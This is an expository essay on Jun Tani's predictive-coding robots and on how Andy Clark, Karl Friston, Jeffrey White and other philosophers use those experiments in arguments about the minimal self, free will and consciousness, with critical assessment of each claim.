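# How philosophers of mind and predictive-processing theorists have taken up Jun Tani's robots

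## Tani's robots and what he says they show about the self

The Japanese roboticist Jun Tani builds robots that learn by predicting what they will sense next, and he argues that their behaviour shows something about the self, free will and consciousness. Tani's *Curriculum Vitae* lists posts at Sony from 1990, the RIKEN Brain Science Institute from 2001, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology from 2012, and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology since 2017. His research programme continues, and Tani's *Recent Presentations* (2026) lists a March talk in Tokyo on robotic minds, predictive coding and active inference. His readers outside robotics include the philosopher Andy Clark, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and several philosophers who study selfhood.

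Tani takes the term prediction error from neuroscience and machine learning, where it means the difference between the input a system predicted and the input it received. Predictive processing, which Tani mostly calls "predictive coding", is the theory that brains perceive and act by predicting sensory input and reducing that error. Active inference is Friston's account of action, in which a body moves to make its own sensory predictions come true. *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world* (Tani and White, 2020), a review Tani wrote with the philosopher Jeffrey White, describes a humanoid robot in which, roughly, a network predicts joint angles and a motor controller moves the arms towards them. Tani's networks are recurrent, meaning that they feed their earlier states back in and so can learn sequences.

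The other vocabulary is philosophical. Phenomenology is the study of experience as people live it, in the tradition of Husserl and Merleau-Ponty. Enactivism is the view that mind consists in a living body's activity in its world, not only in processing in the brain. Tani adopts the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's distinction between the minimal self and the narrative self. The minimal self is the sense, prior to reflection, that an experience or action is one's own. The narrative self extends over time through memory, plans and the stories people tell about themselves. Gallagher finds two components in the minimal self, which do not always occur together. They are a sense of ownership, of being the one who undergoes a movement, and a sense of agency, of being the one who causes it. Someone shoved in a crowd has a sense of ownership of the movement but no sense of agency.

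### The 1998 navigation experiment

Tani's argument about the self began with a small wheeled robot, described in *An Interpretation of the "Self" From the Dynamical Systems Perspective* (Tani, 1998). He was responding to a problem with a common kind of navigating robot, which carried a map of symbols (corridor, corner, branch) with rules for which came next. The program halted when the robot met a landmark that the rules did not allow. The reflex-driven robots that Rodney Brooks championed in the late 1980s avoided this problem only because they made no predictions. Tani wanted a robot that made predictions and kept going when they were wrong.

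His robot had touch sensors and a camera on a turning head. It drove clockwise round a closed workspace, following the outer wall on its left, and on each circuit it passed five landmarks: three corners and two coloured objects. The robot could steer only while the camera followed the wall, so it risked a collision whenever the camera examined an object on the right. It therefore helped the robot to know when an object was coming.

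A recurrent network supplied that knowledge. At each landmark, lower-level networks used the camera image to classify what the landmark was, and the distance the wheels had turned since the last one to classify where it was. The recurrent network combined this with its own stored context to predict the next landmark. It needed the context because corners look much alike and only the history of the trip distinguishes them. It then sent the prediction back to the lower-level networks, which biased their recognition of whatever came next.

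Tani also wrote a rule for how far the robot should rely on its predictions. The program measured how well prediction and perception agreed. When they agreed well, the predictions directed the camera and weighed heavily in recognition, and the robot looked at each object only briefly. When they agreed badly, the predictions counted for less, and the camera alternated between the two sides, with longer looks. This measure of agreement is a number that Tani programmed in, and he calls it an "awareness" property because the robot can use it to tell how familiar its surroundings are.

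After every fifteen landmarks the robot stopped and "slept". During sleep the network trained for 6,000 steps on both the new sequence and sequences it generated from its existing memory, a rough model of how animals may consolidate memories. Tani ran three trials of seven such cycles, so each trial covered 105 landmarks, or about 21 circuits.

In the first two trials the errors fell, rose and fell again, although nobody had touched the workspace. In the third they fell and more or less stayed down. To examine the network's internal dynamics, Tani let it run on its own predictions, with no input from the world, and plotted the states it passed through. In good stretches it cycled through five states, one for each landmark, but in bad stretches it wandered irregularly and sometimes chaotically. He calls these the steady phase and the unsteady phase. In a chaotic system, in the technical sense,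 the rules determine every step, but tiny differences grow so fast that nobody can forecast its behavior for long. The usual measure, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive for chaos. Tani computed 0.0011 at one point in the first trial, which is barely chaotic, and 0.14 at one point in the second.

The difference also showed in the robot's driving. An overhead camera recorded it weaving between the 60th and 74th landmarks of the first trial, where it misdetected corners and objects, and then driving smoothly from the 75th to the 89th. Tani explains the weaving by a loop in which poor prediction makes the robot look longer at objects, the long looks let its path drift, and the drift makes it misread the next landmark. When the robot next sleeps, the network learns from this faulty record, and its predictions change again. If he is right, the unsteadiness comes as much from the robot's moving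 body as from the network.

At the end of the third trial, when the robot had settled, Tani added a sharp corner to the workspace. Errors rose and stayed high for about 60 landmarks, partly because the robot's earlier predictions had been good, so its predictions still carried a lot of weight and tended to override the camera input. The network went through a chaotic period and had settled into a cycle of six states by the fourteenth sleep.

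### From breakdown to self-consciousness

Tani draws a bold conclusion from the way the robot loses its bearings and finds them again. He argues that in the steady phase, everything runs automatically and nothing separates the "subjective mind" from the "objective world". In the unsteady phase, he says, the two become separate, the system attends to the conflict between them, and the robot's "self-consciousness" arises at that moment.

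Tani models his account on Heidegger's example of a carpenter, who functions as a unit with his hammer while the work goes well. When something goes wrong, the carpenter notices the hammer and himself as separate things. Tani finds the same pattern in Merleau-Ponty's remarks on illness, since healthy people pay little attention to their bodies until their bodies fail them. Because the robot's phases come and go, self-consciousness on this account does too. Tani connects this with Galen Strawson's image of the self as a string of pearls, a series of distinct, short-lived selves.

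Tani identifies the self with the whole dynamics that keeps producing both stable phases and breakdowns, as the system's goals pull it towards stability and the limits of its body push it away again. In his view, the self becomes aware during the breakdowns. He adds that a system that settled for good would show no self. This is awkward, because the robot in the third trial had settled, and so would apparently have had no self until Tani added the extra corner.

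Tani says that "subjective mind" is a metaphor for a process that interprets the world through its accumulated experience. He allows that descriptions of the self or consciousness drawn from robots may only ever be metaphorical, and offers his model as one of many possible interpretations.

### Criticality and the later robots

In *Autonomy of 'Self' at Criticality*, Tani (2009) reinterpreted the navigation experiment as a study of the minimal self and asked why the good phases do not last. He argues that success makes the robot fragile. As its errors shrink, its looks get shorter and the images it expects get narrower, until a little noise can make it miss a landmark and lose its place. He compares this to a sandpile that steepens until one more grain sets off an avalanche, a phenomenon that the physicist Per Bak named self-organised criticality.

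Avalanche sizes in Bak's sandpile follow a power law, which means that small avalanches are common and larger ones become rarer in a regular proportion. Tani counted the landmarks between the robot's large errors and found a distribution with a long tail, close to a power law. He concedes that confirming criticality might take a larger dataset. It surely would, because three runs of 105 landmarks contain few such intervals, and a long tail in a small sample can have many causes. In his retelling, he also leaves out the exception and says the errors persisted in all three trials.

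The same paper adds two experiments. In the first, five people each spent an hour facing a Sony humanoid that had learned four arm movements, and tried to find movements they could perform in step with it. The robot used a parametric bias network, which has a few adjustable values that select among learned movements. People fell in and out of step with the robot most often in the middle of a session, when they could predict it some of the time. Most of them said that during this period they occasionally felt as if the robot had a will of its own. Tani concludes that we perceive a self in others when they are only partly predictable. This result concerns when people attribute selves, and it would hold even if the robot had no self.

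The second experiment used a robot arm that had learned to assemble tasks from simple movements. When the experimenter shifted the object halfway through a task, the arm's plan switched back and forth between the old task and the new one before it settled. Over five repetitions the change took from 10 to more than 30 steps, and once the arm knocked the object off the table. Tani locates what he calls the self-referential self in this behaviour. The network has cut a continuous flow of sensation and movement into reusable pieces, so it can represent its own past and future, and the conflict with perception keeps forcing it to revise them. But the rich behaviour appeared only within a limited range of one parameter, the balance between expectation and perception, and the experimenters set that parameter by hand, which is a real limitation for a claim about autonomy. The paper ends by likening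 the robots to Heidegger's "authentic" being, a comparison that Tani calls purely speculative.

### *Exploring Robotic Minds* and after

Tani's *Exploring Robotic Minds* (2016), the book that made the programme widely known, generalises the argument. Tani argues that consciousness and free will become tractable problems once one understands the structure of the conflict between top-down expectation and bottom-up perception. Expectation acts on the world, perception registers the result, and the two repeatedly conflict and adjust to each other.

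Tani's discussion of free will begins with a dynamical account of spontaneous behaviour and then turns to postdiction, in which a later event changes the experience of an earlier one. Tani and White illustrate postdiction with an illusion. Two quick taps on the same spot of the forearm, followed by a third further along, make people feel the second tap closer to the third than it was. They say the brain revises its record of the immediate past to reduce prediction error. Some of Tani's later networks do the same, recomputing their internal state over a window of recent steps whenever an error occurs.

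They trace the spontaneity itself to chaos, noise and the finite experience on which any network trains, and they reject appeals to quantum mechanics. Their word "indeterminism" is a loose one for chaos, since a chaotic system is deterministic. The robots model free will as behaviour that nobody, including the designer, could have predicted in detail.

In *Accounting for the Minimal Self and the Narrative Self*, Tani (2019) argues that a failed prediction involves consciousness because working out what has changed takes considerable effort. In the experiment he bases this on, a network received images of people's movements and predicted the next image. When a person switched to another movement, the error jumped, and within ten steps the network had adjusted its internal state and recovered. Tani writes that the robot should become aware of the gap between itself and the other. But in this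 experiment he used only the visual part of the network, which predicted images and did not move anything, so it is hard to see what it could have a sense of agency over. He treats the narrative self similarly, arguing that a network that can recombine pieces of its experience can represent that experience as episodes.

Tani and White then adjust the central claim. Tani's original paper had looked for self-consciousness only where prediction fails. They now hold that the minimal self is already implicitly present while prediction succeeds, and that it becomes an object of consciousness when prediction breaks down. This fits Gallagher's concept better, since his minimal self exists before any reflection. It also brings their position closer to that of other roboticists. Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered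 architecture model*, trained a simulated humanoid to tell its own body from a rotating mobile above it. They characterise the sense of agency as the experience of a match between the predicted and actual consequences of an action, so on their view successful prediction grounds the self.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these works, the argument runs as follows.

1. A robot that learns to predict its surroundings can swing between good and bad prediction even when the surroundings stay the same. The robot data show this directly, in two trials out of three.
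2. The swings come from the whole loop of looking, steering, recognising and learning, so the body has a share in causing them. The data fit this, and the recorded paths support it. But Tani inferred the loop from watching it run, and he reports no trial with one link cut, for instance with the looking time held constant.
3. When prediction fails, expectation and input come apart and the system's attention turns to the conflict. The error is a measurement. The turn of attention is partly Tani's own design, because he wrote the rule that lengthens the looks when errors rise, and what the robot then looks at is a landmark and not itself.
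4. When a person's smooth dealings with things break down, the person becomes aware of being distinct from them. This premise comes from Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, and no robot bears on it.
5. The robot's breakdown corresponds to the person's, and is therefore a moment of self-consciousness. This is interpretation, and it carries most of the weight. The data establish a similar course of events, smooth running and then trouble. The appeal to effort is the main further reason Tani gives, and in the robots effort means rounds of error correction.
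6. The self is the dynamics that keeps producing such breakdowns, and their unpredictability gives it its autonomy. The near power-law intervals would bear on the unpredictability if a larger dataset confirmed them. Calling the dynamics a self is again interpretation.

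## How Andy Clark and Karl Friston use the robots

Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), a book-length defence of predictive processing, uses Tani's experiments in three places as working examples of how a predicting system could move, recombine what it has learned and do something new. These passages don't use Tani's argument about the self. Friston has worked more closely with Tani and makes larger claims about the robots.

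### Movement without cost functions

Clark first uses the robots on pages 130 and 131, in a chapter on action. An arm can reach a cup by countless paths. Engineers usually use a cost function to choose one. This is a formula that scores each path, for instance by how jerky it is. They also use an inverse model, which computes the motor commands that would produce the desired result.

Clark follows Friston in thinking that brains need neither of these as separate mechanisms. In active inference, reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until sensations from it match the brain's predictions. Someone who has learned to predict smooth movements will make smooth movements, so the predictions replace the cost function.

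Clark cites two experiments in support, one that Yamashita and Tani published in 2008 and one that Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani published in 2011. Both used a small Sony humanoid and a multiple-timescale network, a recurrent network in which some units change slowly and others fast. Tani, in *Self-Organization and Compositionality in Cognitive Brains*, a 2014 review of his own experiments, describes the design. Each unit *i* obeys the equation

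τᵢ · duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + Σₖ wᵢₖIₖ

Here uᵢ is the unit's internal state, the a's are the activities of other units, the I's are sensory inputs, and the w's are learned connection strengths. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the unit changes. If time advances in steps of one, the unit keeps a fraction 1 − 1/τᵢ of its old state at each step and adds 1/τᵢ of its total weighted input.

Yamashita and Tani gave their fast units a time constant of 5 and their slow units a time constant of 70. If the total input to a unit of each kind jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the fast unit reaches 0.2 after one step and 0.89 after ten, while the slow unit reaches only 0.014 and 0.13. The slow units also retain error signals for longer during training, which lets them learn regularities that span a long sequence.

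In the 2008 experiment, a tutor held the robot's arms and guided it through five tasks, most of which involved moving an object in various directions a set number of times. Nobody marked where one movement ended and the next began. The network learned to predict the next camera reading and joint angles, and a feedback controller used these predictions to move the joints. In 25 test trials, the robot dropped the object once.

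The researchers then retrained only the connections in the slow part of the network, on two new sequences, and the robot performed both. The fast part had evidently stored movements that the slow part could put in a new order. When the researchers added noise to the slow units, the robot repeated movements the wrong number of times, for example lifting the object four times instead of the three it had learned, but it always finished one movement before starting the next. The robot could perform both new sequences only when the slow units were much slower than the fast ones. It failed when their time constants were equal, or only twice as large in the slow part.

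Nobody wrote a cost function for the arm's path, so the experiment fits Clark's description. But the tutor had already chosen the path by physically moving the robot's arms. The robot reproduced those movements and never had to choose among the countless ways of reaching. Clark concedes the general point. He says that his approach shifts the burden onto acquiring the right predictions, and he quotes Friston's remark that there is "no free lunch" in the exchange. In these experiments, the tutor took on much of that burden by demonstrating the movements.

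Tani also differs from Clark and Friston over the inverse model. He suggests that the motor cortex works backward from the predicted limb movements to the commands that would achieve them, a step Clark and Friston want to remove. The robots cannot settle the disagreement, because their networks predict joint angles directly and the feedback controller then works much like a reflex.

### Imitation, commands and "grounded abstractions"

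Clark returns to Tani on pages 161 and 162, after arguing that the same model could serve for acting, understanding other people's actions and imagining actions. His example is the parametric bias network, the type used in the humanoid whose human partners tried to move in step with it.

The network predicts the next sensory state from the current one, its stored context, its connection weights and a few bias values. All the learned behaviours share the same weights, but each has its own bias values. During training, the network runs through a taught sequence, compares its predictions with the record, and passes the error backwards to adjust the weights and bias values. The trained network generates a behaviour when that behaviour's bias values are held fixed. It can also recognise a behaviour by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the bias values until its predictions fit.

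A hypothetical network illustrates how recognition works. It has a single bias value, p, and predicts that a hand will move 10p centimetres at each step. It has learned a slow wave, with p = 0.2, and a fast wave, with p = 0.8. It is set for the slow wave when someone in front of it starts the fast one.

1. The network predicts a movement of 2 cm and observes 8 cm, an error of 6.
2. The update rule adds 0.05 times the error to p, which rises from 0.2 to 0.5.
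3. The next prediction is 5 cm, the error is 3, and p rises to 0.65.
4. The next prediction is 6.5 cm, the error is 1.5, and p rises to 0.725.

The error halves each time, and p approaches 0.8, the value for the fast wave. If the network's predictions also drive a robot's arm, the robot will by now be producing the fast wave too, which is a simple form of imitation.

The real networks do this with more values and over a stretch of time. In one experiment that Tani reviews, a humanoid robot learned to play with a ball in two ways, by rolling it from side to side or by grasping it at the centre, lifting it and dropping it. At every step the program reran the last 30 steps 50 times to find the bias values that best fitted where the ball had been. At around step 180 of one run, the rolling ball happened to come slightly nearer the centre than predicted. The error shifted the bias values towards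 those for grasping, which made the arm push the ball further towards the centre. This reinforced the change, and the robot soon switched to grasping altogether.

Clark mentions imitation only briefly. Besides Tani's work, he cites a 2009 study by Ogata and colleagues in which a robot watched another agent handle an object and then copied the action. The robot allowed for the difference in viewpoint by applying learned transformations to its model of itself. Clark also describes a 2005 command-following experiment by Sugita and Tani, which is the best evidence here for his point about recombination.

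Sugita and Tani gave a wheeled robot a camera, a simple arm and two parametric bias networks, one for words and one for sensation and movement. Red, blue and green objects always stood to its left, centre and right, respectively. The commands combined three verbs (point, push, hit) with six nouns (red, blue, green, left, centre, right), which made 18 sentences but only nine actions, because each object could be named by its colour or its position. During training, each network adjusted its bias values to reduce its own errors and to bring them closer to the other network's values. The word network could then find bias values for a command, and the movement network could use the same values to produce the action.

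The researchers paired only 14 of the 18 sentences with actions, but the robot carried out all 18 correctly. When they mapped the bias values for the sentences, they found a rough grid, with verbs along one direction and nouns along the other. The four unpaired sentences were also in the positions that matched their verbs and nouns. The result held for three different choices of the four sentences, but the robot lost the ability when the researchers left out more than four.

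Clark calls what such networks learn "grounded abstractions". Classical artificial intelligence explained how a mind can recombine what it knows by supposing that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, like those of a grammar. In Clark's view, these robots acquire reusable, recombinable abstractions by learning to predict, and the abstractions stay tied to the movements and sensations they came from. He adds that the demonstrations are "restricted in scope".

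The robot had already practised the movements for the four sentences missing from its training, only without the words, so it matched each new sentence to a familiar action and did not compose a new action. The designers also gave each word its own input unit, so they supplied one set of discrete symbols themselves. The network did learn how the sentences relate to one another in meaning, which nobody had programmed. But a grid of verbs and nouns does not nest one relation inside another or generalise over "all" and "some", as human thought can. Tani expects that a command such as "put A on B" would need a third dimension, and warns that further dimensions might demand more examples than a robot could learn from.

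Clark also credits the achievement to "probabilistic" learning in "hierarchical" settings, but neither word fits the command network very well. Its two halves sit side by side, and its bias values are single best estimates with no measure of uncertainty.

### Chaos and new sequences of action

The third use, on pages 274 and 275, concerns how a system that only reduces its prediction errors could produce anything new. Clark suggests that the brain's model of the world may never be quite stable, so that it keeps wandering around the edges of what it has learned, and that this might help to explain where new ideas come from. His main robotic evidence is the 2011 experiment.

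Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011), in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, asked whether a network with no source of randomness could learn to behave unpredictably. A tutor guided the humanoid's hands to move a block from one of three positions to one of the other two, choosing at random each time. The training data were 24 sequences of 20 moves.

The network had three levels. The bottom level had 16 small expert networks with a time constant of 2, each able to produce a piece of movement. The middle level, with a time constant of 20, selected among the experts, and the slow top level, with a time constant of 100, influenced the middle one.

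When the researchers started the trained robot from a stored initial state, it repeated the corresponding taught sequence for about seven moves on average and then departed from it, producing orders of moves that had never occurred in training. Over 300 moves, it chose each of the two available destinations between 40% and 60% of the time, close to the tutor's even odds. When the researchers changed the odds of one move in the training data to 25% or 12.5%, the networks' choices mostly shifted to match.

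To rule out noise from the robot's sensors and motors as the cause, they also ran the network on its own predictions and computed Lyapunov exponents, which are positive when a system is chaotic. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights. The slow level was chaotic in 94 of them and the middle level in none. The chaos was weak, with an average exponent of about 0.0005 in the slow level.

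The researchers then brought the timescales closer together by lowering the slow level's time constant from 100 to 50 and to 20. The slow level's average exponent fell below zero, but the network as a whole was still chaotic because the chaos had spread through all of it. This made no particular difference to the sequences the network produced while it ran on its own predictions. But when the robot held a real block, it became unstable and dropped the block more often.

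Namikawa and colleagues also removed the slow level. In a network with well-separated timescales, this left each action intact but largely eliminated variation in the order of actions. In networks with closer timescales, it impaired the individual actions. Keeping the chaos in the slow units evidently let the robot vary the order of its actions without disrupting the actions themselves.

Clark takes the same lesson from the experiment, though he calls the results "preliminary". He describes the arrangement as emergent, since nobody specified where the chaos should arise. This is fair, although the researchers set the time constants by hand and trained the bottom level before the upper ones. The chaos also appeared less often when the training sequences were shorter, and a network without chaos often got stuck in a fixed state after repeating what it had been taught.

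A simple program that picked each move at random could have produced the same statistics. Namikawa and colleagues prefer chaos because it lets one mechanism produce both spontaneous and deliberate behaviour, which Clark also finds attractive. When the network starts from a stored state, it repeats a particular sequence, but it begins to deviate after only about seven moves.

Clark's suggestion about new ideas goes much further than the experiment. The robot recombined familiar moves with roughly the probabilities it had been trained on. It had no problem to solve and no way to judge which sequences were better. Creative thinking needs a way to pick out good combinations, which the experiment did not address. Clark does phrase the idea as a question and labels part of it speculation.

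### Are the networks examples of predictive processing?

Clark calls the 2011 simulations "formally closely related" to predictive-processing models (p. 274), but never says outright that Tani's models are examples of them. He lists an article by Tani among discussions of how layered models can represent nested structure (p. 172), and includes Tani in a survey of approaches that differ from the architecture Clark's book describes (p. 299). Tani is similarly careful, and writes that his model is "formally related" to predictive coding and formally similar to active inference.

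The resemblance is substantial, since the networks learn by reducing prediction error, the slow levels shape what the fast levels predict, and predictions of joint angles produce movement. But in the architecture Clark describes, predictions flow down through the levels and only errors flow up. In the 2011 network, the sensory readings themselves went up to the middle level, which relayed them to the slow level. Errors travelled through the network during training, by backpropagation through time, and Namikawa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether real neurons could do anything like it. The parametric bias network is a closer match because it keeps using its errors to correct itself while the robot acts.

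The larger difference concerns precision-weighting, which means giving a prediction error more influence the more reliable the system estimates it to be. Clark uses it to explain how one model can serve both acting and watching. If predicting the feel of a movement causes the movement, then someone who watches another person reach for a cup should reach as well. Clark answers that the watcher's brain gives less weight to errors about its own body, so it can use the model without moving.

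Tani's early robots had no mechanism for this. In the ball experiment, only errors about the ball's position changed the bias values, because the designers had arranged it that way. A network "imagined" a movement because the researchers had disconnected its sensory input and fed its predictions back in. The robots therefore support Clark's claim that one model can do several jobs, but they do not test his account of how a brain switches between them.

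There are partial exceptions. Namikawa and colleagues' training procedure estimated how noisy the sensory signals were. This is a rudimentary measure of reliability, but not the moment-to-moment adjustment Clark has in mind. The 1998 navigation robot adjusted the influence of its predictions as it went along, using a rule Tani wrote himself, but Clark does not discuss it.

Whether Tani's networks fit Clark's theory depends on how strictly the theory is defined. In the loose version Clark gives on page 133, perception and action both depend on layered probabilistic models and work together to reduce prediction error. Tani's networks come close to this version, though it is doubtful whether they are probabilistic. They fall short of the full theory because they lack the part Clark relies on most when he discusses attention, the sense of agency and psychosis.

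### The endorsements

Friston has collaborated with Tani, so his praise for the robots is not fully independent. Tani thanks him for advice on the 2014 review, and *Self-Organization and Compositionality in Cognitive Brains: Further Thoughts*, a two-page sequel by Tani, Friston and Haykin (2014), directly follows the review in the same issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE*.

In an endorsement for Tani's *Exploring Robotic Minds*, Friston writes that Tani has created robots that "show true intentionality" and engage with people through mimicry, much as a small child does. He also credits the book with covering the emergence of free will in synthetic brains.

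"Intentionality" could mean two things here. Tani uses "intentional state" as a technical term for the bias values, or for the starting state of the slow units, so his robots have intentional states by definition. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought is about something, as a belief about a ball is about the ball. Showing that a robot has intentionality in this sense would require an argument that the bias values are about the ball for the robot, not only for the researchers who interpret them. The word "true" suggests that Friston means something like this, but he gives no argument in the endorsement, and a few lines recommending a book are weak evidence of his considered view.

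Clark also endorsed *Exploring Robotic Minds*, calling it "an instant classic" and praising Tani for keeping the phenomenology of subjective experience in sight throughout. But chapter 7 of Clark's own book, *Surfing Uncertainty*, which discusses agency, emotion and the feeling of being present in a real world, never mentions Tani. Clark wrote it before *Exploring Robotic Minds* appeared, though Tani's 1998 and 2009 papers on the self had been in print for years. The chapter relies heavily on precision-weighting, which may be one reason it leaves out the robots. Clark is also cautious about conscious experience, which he lists near the end of *Surfing Uncertainty* among the topics on which the extension of predictive processing "remains murky at best".

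## What philosophers working with Tani take from the robots

Jeffrey White, the philosopher who wrote the 2020 review of selfhood with Tani, treats the robots as central to the question of conscious experience, whereas Clark mostly discusses them without raising it. White and Tani published three papers in 2016 and 2017 arguing that robots can reveal something about consciousness that brain research alone cannot. The last is White and Tani (2017), *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches to Understanding the Structure*.

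### "Is anyone home?"

The series starts from the philosopher Piotr Boltuc's question about intelligent machines, "Is anyone home?" Boltuc thinks a machine could be conscious, and advises engineers to find whatever in the brain generates first-person awareness and build it. He edited the newsletter that published the papers, the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017).

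White and Tani doubt that consciousness has a single generator. When they ask what the "mineness" of experience depends on, each candidate leads them to another. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tend to choose short-term rewards and seem oblivious to the future. A drinker in an alcohol blackout can walk and talk but forms almost no memories, because alcohol disturbs the hippocampus. White and Tani think a sense of self needs both a future, which the first group has lost, and a past, which the drinker has lost. They conclude that consciousness belongs to a whole agent interacting with its world over time.

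This is a decent argument against a single seat for the sense of self, but it changes Boltuc's question. He was asking about bare awareness, which a drinker may have plenty of during a blackout and later forget. White and Tani accept that their notion is much richer than his, and call it "most-consciousness", from the initials of "mine, other, self, temporal".

They argue for using robots because researchers can record every stage of a network's development and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. They hope that complete information about a robot's dynamics will overcome the privacy of experience. That seems too hopeful, since a complete record of internal states is still made from outside. But robots do have a practical advantage, because researchers can change one part and rerun the experiment, as Tani's group did when it altered the timescales of the slow units.

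### Simulated and formal consciousness

The third paper responds to John Searle, who holds that consciousness is a biological phenomenon caused by brains. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle thinks a computer running a program doesn't understand its output either. He allows that an artefact could be conscious if it duplicated the brain's causal powers rather than merely simulating them.

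White and Tani reply by distinguishing simulated consciousness from formal consciousness. Simulated consciousness approximates conscious behaviour, for instance to pass a Turing test, and need not contain the processes that make something conscious. Formal consciousness "represents the structural dynamics essential to consciousness", whatever the system is made of, and they give three necessary conditions for it.

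1. The system must keep reconciling what it intends with what it perceives, as it moves between stable and unstable states.
2. It must develop a "private language", meaning internal states whose significance comes from its own history, and be able to generalise these into common terms.
3. It must share a world of objects with other agents, which gives those common terms their footing.

White and Tani classify Tani's robots as formally conscious. They find it hard to see how Searle's argument applies to the robots, because the robots predict their input from experience and revise themselves when their predictions are wrong.

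Searle could reply that the person in the Chinese room could work through Tani's equations by hand, including the prediction errors, and understand no more than before. White and Tani substitute the free-energy principle, Friston's mathematical account of how living things keep themselves intact, for the biological material, but Searle disputes that anything can replace that material.

The distinction is still useful for sorting research, because it separates attempts to model a process from attempts to imitate its results. But White and Tani introduce formal consciousness as the aim of a kind of research, and by the end they treat it as a property of the machine. Their three conditions are only necessary, so meeting them all would not show that a robot is conscious. The first condition is Tani's own thesis about breakdown, so the distinction cannot be evidence for that thesis. In their conclusion,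 they suggest that people fail to recognise consciousness in such a machine because they shrink from the same struggle in themselves, but this explanation of people's doubts gives them no reason to change their minds.

The thesis sets White and Tani apart from their natural allies. They argue that a system that only reduced its errors would settle into equilibrium, and that a system that fit the world perfectly would be conscious of nothing. They conclude that the free-energy principle alone cannot explain consciousness. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole. White and Tani think this puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because they locate consciousness in the moments when that unity breaks down and the system rebuilds it.

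Their example of this is an experiment on free will. Tani taught a robot several sequences of movement, which it then recombined on its own, and he occasionally took hold of its hands to correct it. The force between his hands and the robot's became an error signal, which altered the network's internal state. The robot would then start a different, unexpected movement, and Tani identified these surprises with free will. White and Tani say that new patterns were more likely during such conflicts, but they give no counts and describe no comparison with random pushes, which might have produced just as many new patterns.

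White and Tani think the robots formalise "most-consciousness", the kind a person has when they are making coffee automatically and a spilt drop of milk interrupts them. They use "myth-consciousness" for the ability to consider one's whole life as an object, as a novelist considers a character's life. Tani's robots were not built for that, though White and Tani believe they have the potential for it.

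### How a prediction error becomes a self

Tani and White, in the 2020 review, are more careful. They hardly mention formal consciousness and instead match features of the networks to Gallagher's minimal and narrative selves. The ball-playing humanoid is their main example for the minimal self. Its parametric bias network tries to minimise this quantity over a stretch of time:

½ Σₜ [ ‖Xₜ − X̂ₜ‖² / (Nₒσ²) + ‖pbₜ‖² / Nₚ ]

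Here Xₜ is what the robot senses at step t, X̂ₜ is what it predicted, and pbₜ is the set of bias values. Nₒ and Nₚ count the sensory and bias values, and σ is the assumed spread of the predictions. The first term grows with prediction error, and the second discourages extreme bias values. Tani and White show that the formula matches Friston's free energy under simplifying assumptions, one of which fixes the network's uncertainty about its bias values in advance.

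They then interpret the bias values as the robot's intention, and the jump in error when the ball strays to the centre as the moment when the minimal self becomes an object of consciousness. They argue that the effort of reducing the error brings an awareness of the gap between the robot's routine and what the situation requires.

The experiment doesn't support the word "effort" very well. The program ran a fixed number of rounds of adjustment at every step, whether or not the ball had gone astray. Only the sizes of the error and the correction changed during the breakdown, so the robot did no more computation than usual.

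Their account is also in tension with the theory of agency they borrow. They follow Gallagher in linking the sense of agency to a match between intention and anticipated outcome. On this theory, a mismatch leaves some people with schizophrenia feeling that somebody else is controlling them. Their account therefore implies that a mismatch both weakens the sense of self and brings the self to consciousness. Both could be true if people notice their agency only as it starts to fail. But someone would have to test that on people, and the robots' error signal is consistent with either effect.

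To discuss the narrative self, Tani and White turn to a 1996 experiment with a mobile robot called Yamabico. Yamabico steered itself through an obstacle course, and an experimenter arbitrarily chose a branch at each fork. It passed about 200 forks before its battery ran down. While the battery charged, the robot's recurrent network learned to predict the sensor reading at the next fork from the current reading and the choice of branch. The researchers then specified a goal by the sensor reading the robot would get there, and the network searched for branch choices that led to it by a short route. It found several plans, including one along a path the robot had never taken.

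Tani and White see the beginnings of a narrative self in this ability to compose both factual and fictional sequences. They argue that the ability comes from experiencing movements in varied orders. A robot that always experiences movements in the order A, B, C learns them as a single chunk. If it also experiences A, B, A and A, C, B, it has to divide the sequences into reusable pieces. They compare this with the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea that people tell stories to reconcile experiences that seem hopelessly contradictory.

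The point about learning is sound, but the comparison is loose. A fork that leads left on one day and right on the next doesn't contradict anything. A route plan also falls short of a narrative self because nothing in it represents Yamabico as the one who took the earlier trips. Tani and White claim only that composition can "provide a basis" for a narrative self, and they look to later work on language for the rest.

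### Sharing control with a robot

Two further studies apply Tani's ideas to other fields. One is about primary intersubjectivity, the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen's term for how infants and mothers coordinate face to face before the infant has any concepts of minds. Gallagher made it central to his "interaction theory", according to which people mostly understand one another directly, by interacting, and only occasionally by theorising about hidden mental states or simulating them.

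Chame, Ahmadi and Tani (2020), in *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference*, tried to reproduce something like this with a virtual robot, a red dot that draws on a computer screen. They taught its network seven closed strokes that together outline a young macaw: the left eye, head, beak, neck, right wing, belly and left wing. The network learned each stroke separately, but not how to move from one to another. A person could hold down a key and pull the dot with the mouse. When they did, the program weighted the person's movement at 0.9 and the robot's at 0.1, by analogy with a mother gently moving her baby's hand.

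The researchers ran several trials and reported the most interesting one, which lasted about three minutes and 20 seconds. The person intervened eight times and afterwards said which stroke they had wanted the robot to draw each time. The robot switched to that stroke six times. In the fourth intervention, the person tried for the neck but the robot switched to the left wing, and in the eighth it stayed on the right wing. A separate network classified both partners' movements from moment to moment to show how soon they agreed. In some interventions they agreed early, but the person kept pulling longer than necessary.

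Chame and colleagues conclude that the robot sometimes adapted to the person and sometimes showed a strong intention of its own, to which the person had to adapt. The person's own account doesn't quite support the second claim. The person failed to get the neck on the fourth attempt, then tried for it again on the fifth and succeeded, which looks more like persistence than adaptation.

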